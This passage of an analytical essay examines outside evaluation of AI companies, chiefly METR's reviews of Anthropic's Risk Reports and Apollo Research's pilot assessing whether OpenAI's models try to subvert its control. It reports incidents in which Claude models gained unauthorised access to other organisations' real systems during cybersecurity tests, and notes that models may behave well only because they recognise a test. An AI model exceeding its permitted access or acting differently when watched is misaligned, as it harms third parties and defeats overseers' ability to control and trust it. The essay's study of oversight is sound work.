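| Redaction | Anthropic can remove some sensitive material | Not settled in September | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Not settled in September | Two reports |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The company chose the evaluator in every case, a choice it would lose under a pooled fund. The evaluators can't block a release, so their influence, like that of the Pentagon's test office, depends on what they can publish.

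### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert OpenAI's control.
2. Demanding tests do not lead models to try it.
3. Models have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model were reasoning about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

One report will cover the first claim and the other will cover the rest. Apollo must include its methods and limitations in both, along with any questions it could not answer.

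OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is hard to enforce because almost any serious finding about a company's training will rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality when it also wants to hide an unfavourable finding. Apollo's better protection is its right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. If Apollo reports that it doubts the third claim and that OpenAI removed the evidence, readers can at least ask OpenAI about that claim.

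A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. Otherwise, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule, because employees can be wrong and a published report shouldn't rest on gossip. The rule may also protect staff, who can talk without expecting to be quoted. But it makes conversations useful mainly for finding documents, so a problem that left no record could stay unpublished. Finding documents this way also depends on staff talking, which some may be reluctant to do after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

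Because Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a fact, readers can treat the refusal as a bad sign, as the authority does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Readers still have to guess how bad the missing fact is, because OpenAI would presumably refuse to confirm either a trade secret or an embarrassing lapse.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports have already been published, so they give a better idea of what outsiders can change. The most detailed came out in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher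 within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in Anthropic's survey of its staff. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% so gave the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, although a 45% chance would hardly support a claim of very low risk. The introduction described the survey to staff as a main input for ruling the danger in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, because its own experiments had shown that developers are bad at estimating AI's effect on their work.

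Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but not the other 11. Similarly, the analysts at the invented records office rechecked only the documents the tool had got wrong. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their minds, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but it had still counted the missing answer as a "no".

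METR wrote two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's report as published and one of the report as Anthropic planned to revise it. It recommends that readers use the original version. METR dropped two criticisms from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. It kept its criticisms of the answer options, the framing and the sample. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May, and the review led to two corrections to the text and some advice for the next survey. METR had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026).

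Both versions of METR's May review agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated an important field after months of public use. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than its decision process, a difference that a reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed.

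### An incident that Anthropic had missed

Preparing evidence for METR may have changed more than any criticism METR has published. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a test supplier's mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts.

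In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its search for incidents had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found no further cases as serious.

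The episode suggests that an independent evaluator can improve insiders' checks, as the Pentagon's test office seems to have done. However, METR did not find the fourth incident itself, and Anthropic might have found it eventually.

### Low risk, for an uncomfortable reason

In its next Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The review agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

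If a model is safe because it could not do much damage, some of that safety disappears each time Anthropic makes a more capable one, whereas good alignment training might carry over. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

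Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. During the May review, Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable and embarrassing.

Outside reviews are limited by the subjects they cover. METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on these weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to judge automation in that field. SecureBio may fill this gap if Anthropic gives it a comparable role.

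### More access and less to publish

METR published two more assessments on 5 November, based on much deeper access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

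The main measure was an index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR published this range, whereas an evaluator with a stake in the result could have picked a convenient number from it.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Anthropic's public sentence was literally consistent with this, but "roughly two" would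 have told readers more. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording was not simply an attempt to hide a larger number.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic declared in its stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. METR's work may have influenced this declaration, but securities law may have too.

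Most readers cannot check METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, especially for people who worry that AI is advancing too quickly, but it applies to nearly everything an evaluator would need to show when assessing how fast a company is advancing.

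The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic changed as its access grew:

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The report and selected internal documents | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

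The early lack of redactions was weaker evidence of openness than it looked, because there is little to redact when an evaluator sees little confidential information. The newer terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures let readers see how much they are taking on trust.

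METR used a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report, in which it could disclose non-public facts only with the companies' approval. METR designed the exercise to run periodically instead of before each release, which should reduce the pressure of launch deadlines on evaluators.

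### Rivals as evaluators

Rival AI companies can also act as outside evaluators. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. A rival has the skills and computing power that many outside evaluators lack, and it does not depend on the company it evaluates for repeat business.

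VentureBeat reported that models trained to reason before answering generally resisted attempts to get round their safeguards. Anthropic also found in its own tests that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude. That result is fairly credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to want it, although both companies have replaced these models many times since.

A company testing a rival's model could be biased in either direction. It gains if the model looks unsafe, and it can make a good model fail by its choice of test. But when two companies test each other, each also has a reason to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. Anthropic observed that designing such tests "involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom", which leaves plenty of room for either bias. The main benefit may be that each company's model is tested on questions the company did not write.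 The exercise did not give either company access to the other's training data, logs or staff, and competitors would have good reason to refuse it.

### The argument about METR

The evaluator's trustworthiness matters a lot if the public can't see the evidence. Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

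The first objection rests on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. METR's financial rules are stricter. According to its website, METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, is funded mainly by donations and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. But it uses a lot of free access to their models for its evaluations and research, so a company that fell out with METR could disrupt more than one review.

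Evaluators who refuse a company's money can still be influenced by friends who work there. The forensic experts in the American experiment favoured their side after a 15-minute meeting with a lawyer, and METR's staff may have known people at Anthropic for years. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in print, and people who move between these organisations don't always sympathise with their former employers. Tom Cunningham, the economist who criticised OpenAI after leaving it, is on METR's technical staff. Anthropic already bans close personal ties for its formal outside reviewers, and it could answer part of this objection by extending the ban to every embedded evaluator.

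The staffing objection is easier to quantify. METR lists 27 technical staff to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The eleven-week assessment took about half a year of one person's work. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would take about two years of one person's work if all six people work full-time. Money is probably not the main obstacle for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. Finding qualified people with no ties to the companies may be harder.

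Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and Amodei's comparison with banking fails on this point because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. OpenAI can also end its agreements. An evaluator that lost its access could tell the public, which would deter a company that cares about its reputation from ending the agreement. The deterrent would be weakest when the evaluator was about to find something that would embarrass the company more than ending the agreement would. Illinois will give auditors of the largest developers a legal right to the evidence they need, but only from 2028.

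METR's defenders can reply that hardly anyone else could do the job. An ordinary auditor would not know that a model might behave well only because it recognised a test, and few AI experts have no friends at the leading companies. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. The need for expertise is a good reason to use METR, but a weaker reason to rely on METR alone. Accenture has a financial tie to Anthropic and METR has social ones, so their biases may differ, and a finding that both supported independently would be more convincing.

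Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned against talk of "auditing" when companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and there are no settled methods for testing whether an AI would try to seize control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Less than six weeks later, METR had to publish an assessment without most of its best evidence.

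### Rules for independence

Some evaluators have set their own rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research asks its clients for a market rate but refuses payment that depends on the outcome. It does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of its evaluation. These rules address bribes and shareholdings, but they don't remove the incentive to keep a client. METR avoids that problem by taking no fee, though it still depends on the companies for access.

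A shared standard could give evaluators more bargaining power. If one evaluator insists on the right to publish and another doesn't, a company can hire the second. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. These minimums help only if evaluators are willing to turn down work that doesn't meet them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of limited length to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and depends partly on what OpenAI is willing to attest, so it is far from the highest level. METR's work inside Anthropic comes closer on access and duration. But Anthropic itself noticed the missing transcripts in August,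 and an evaluator at the highest level would need to be able to find such a gap without the company's help.
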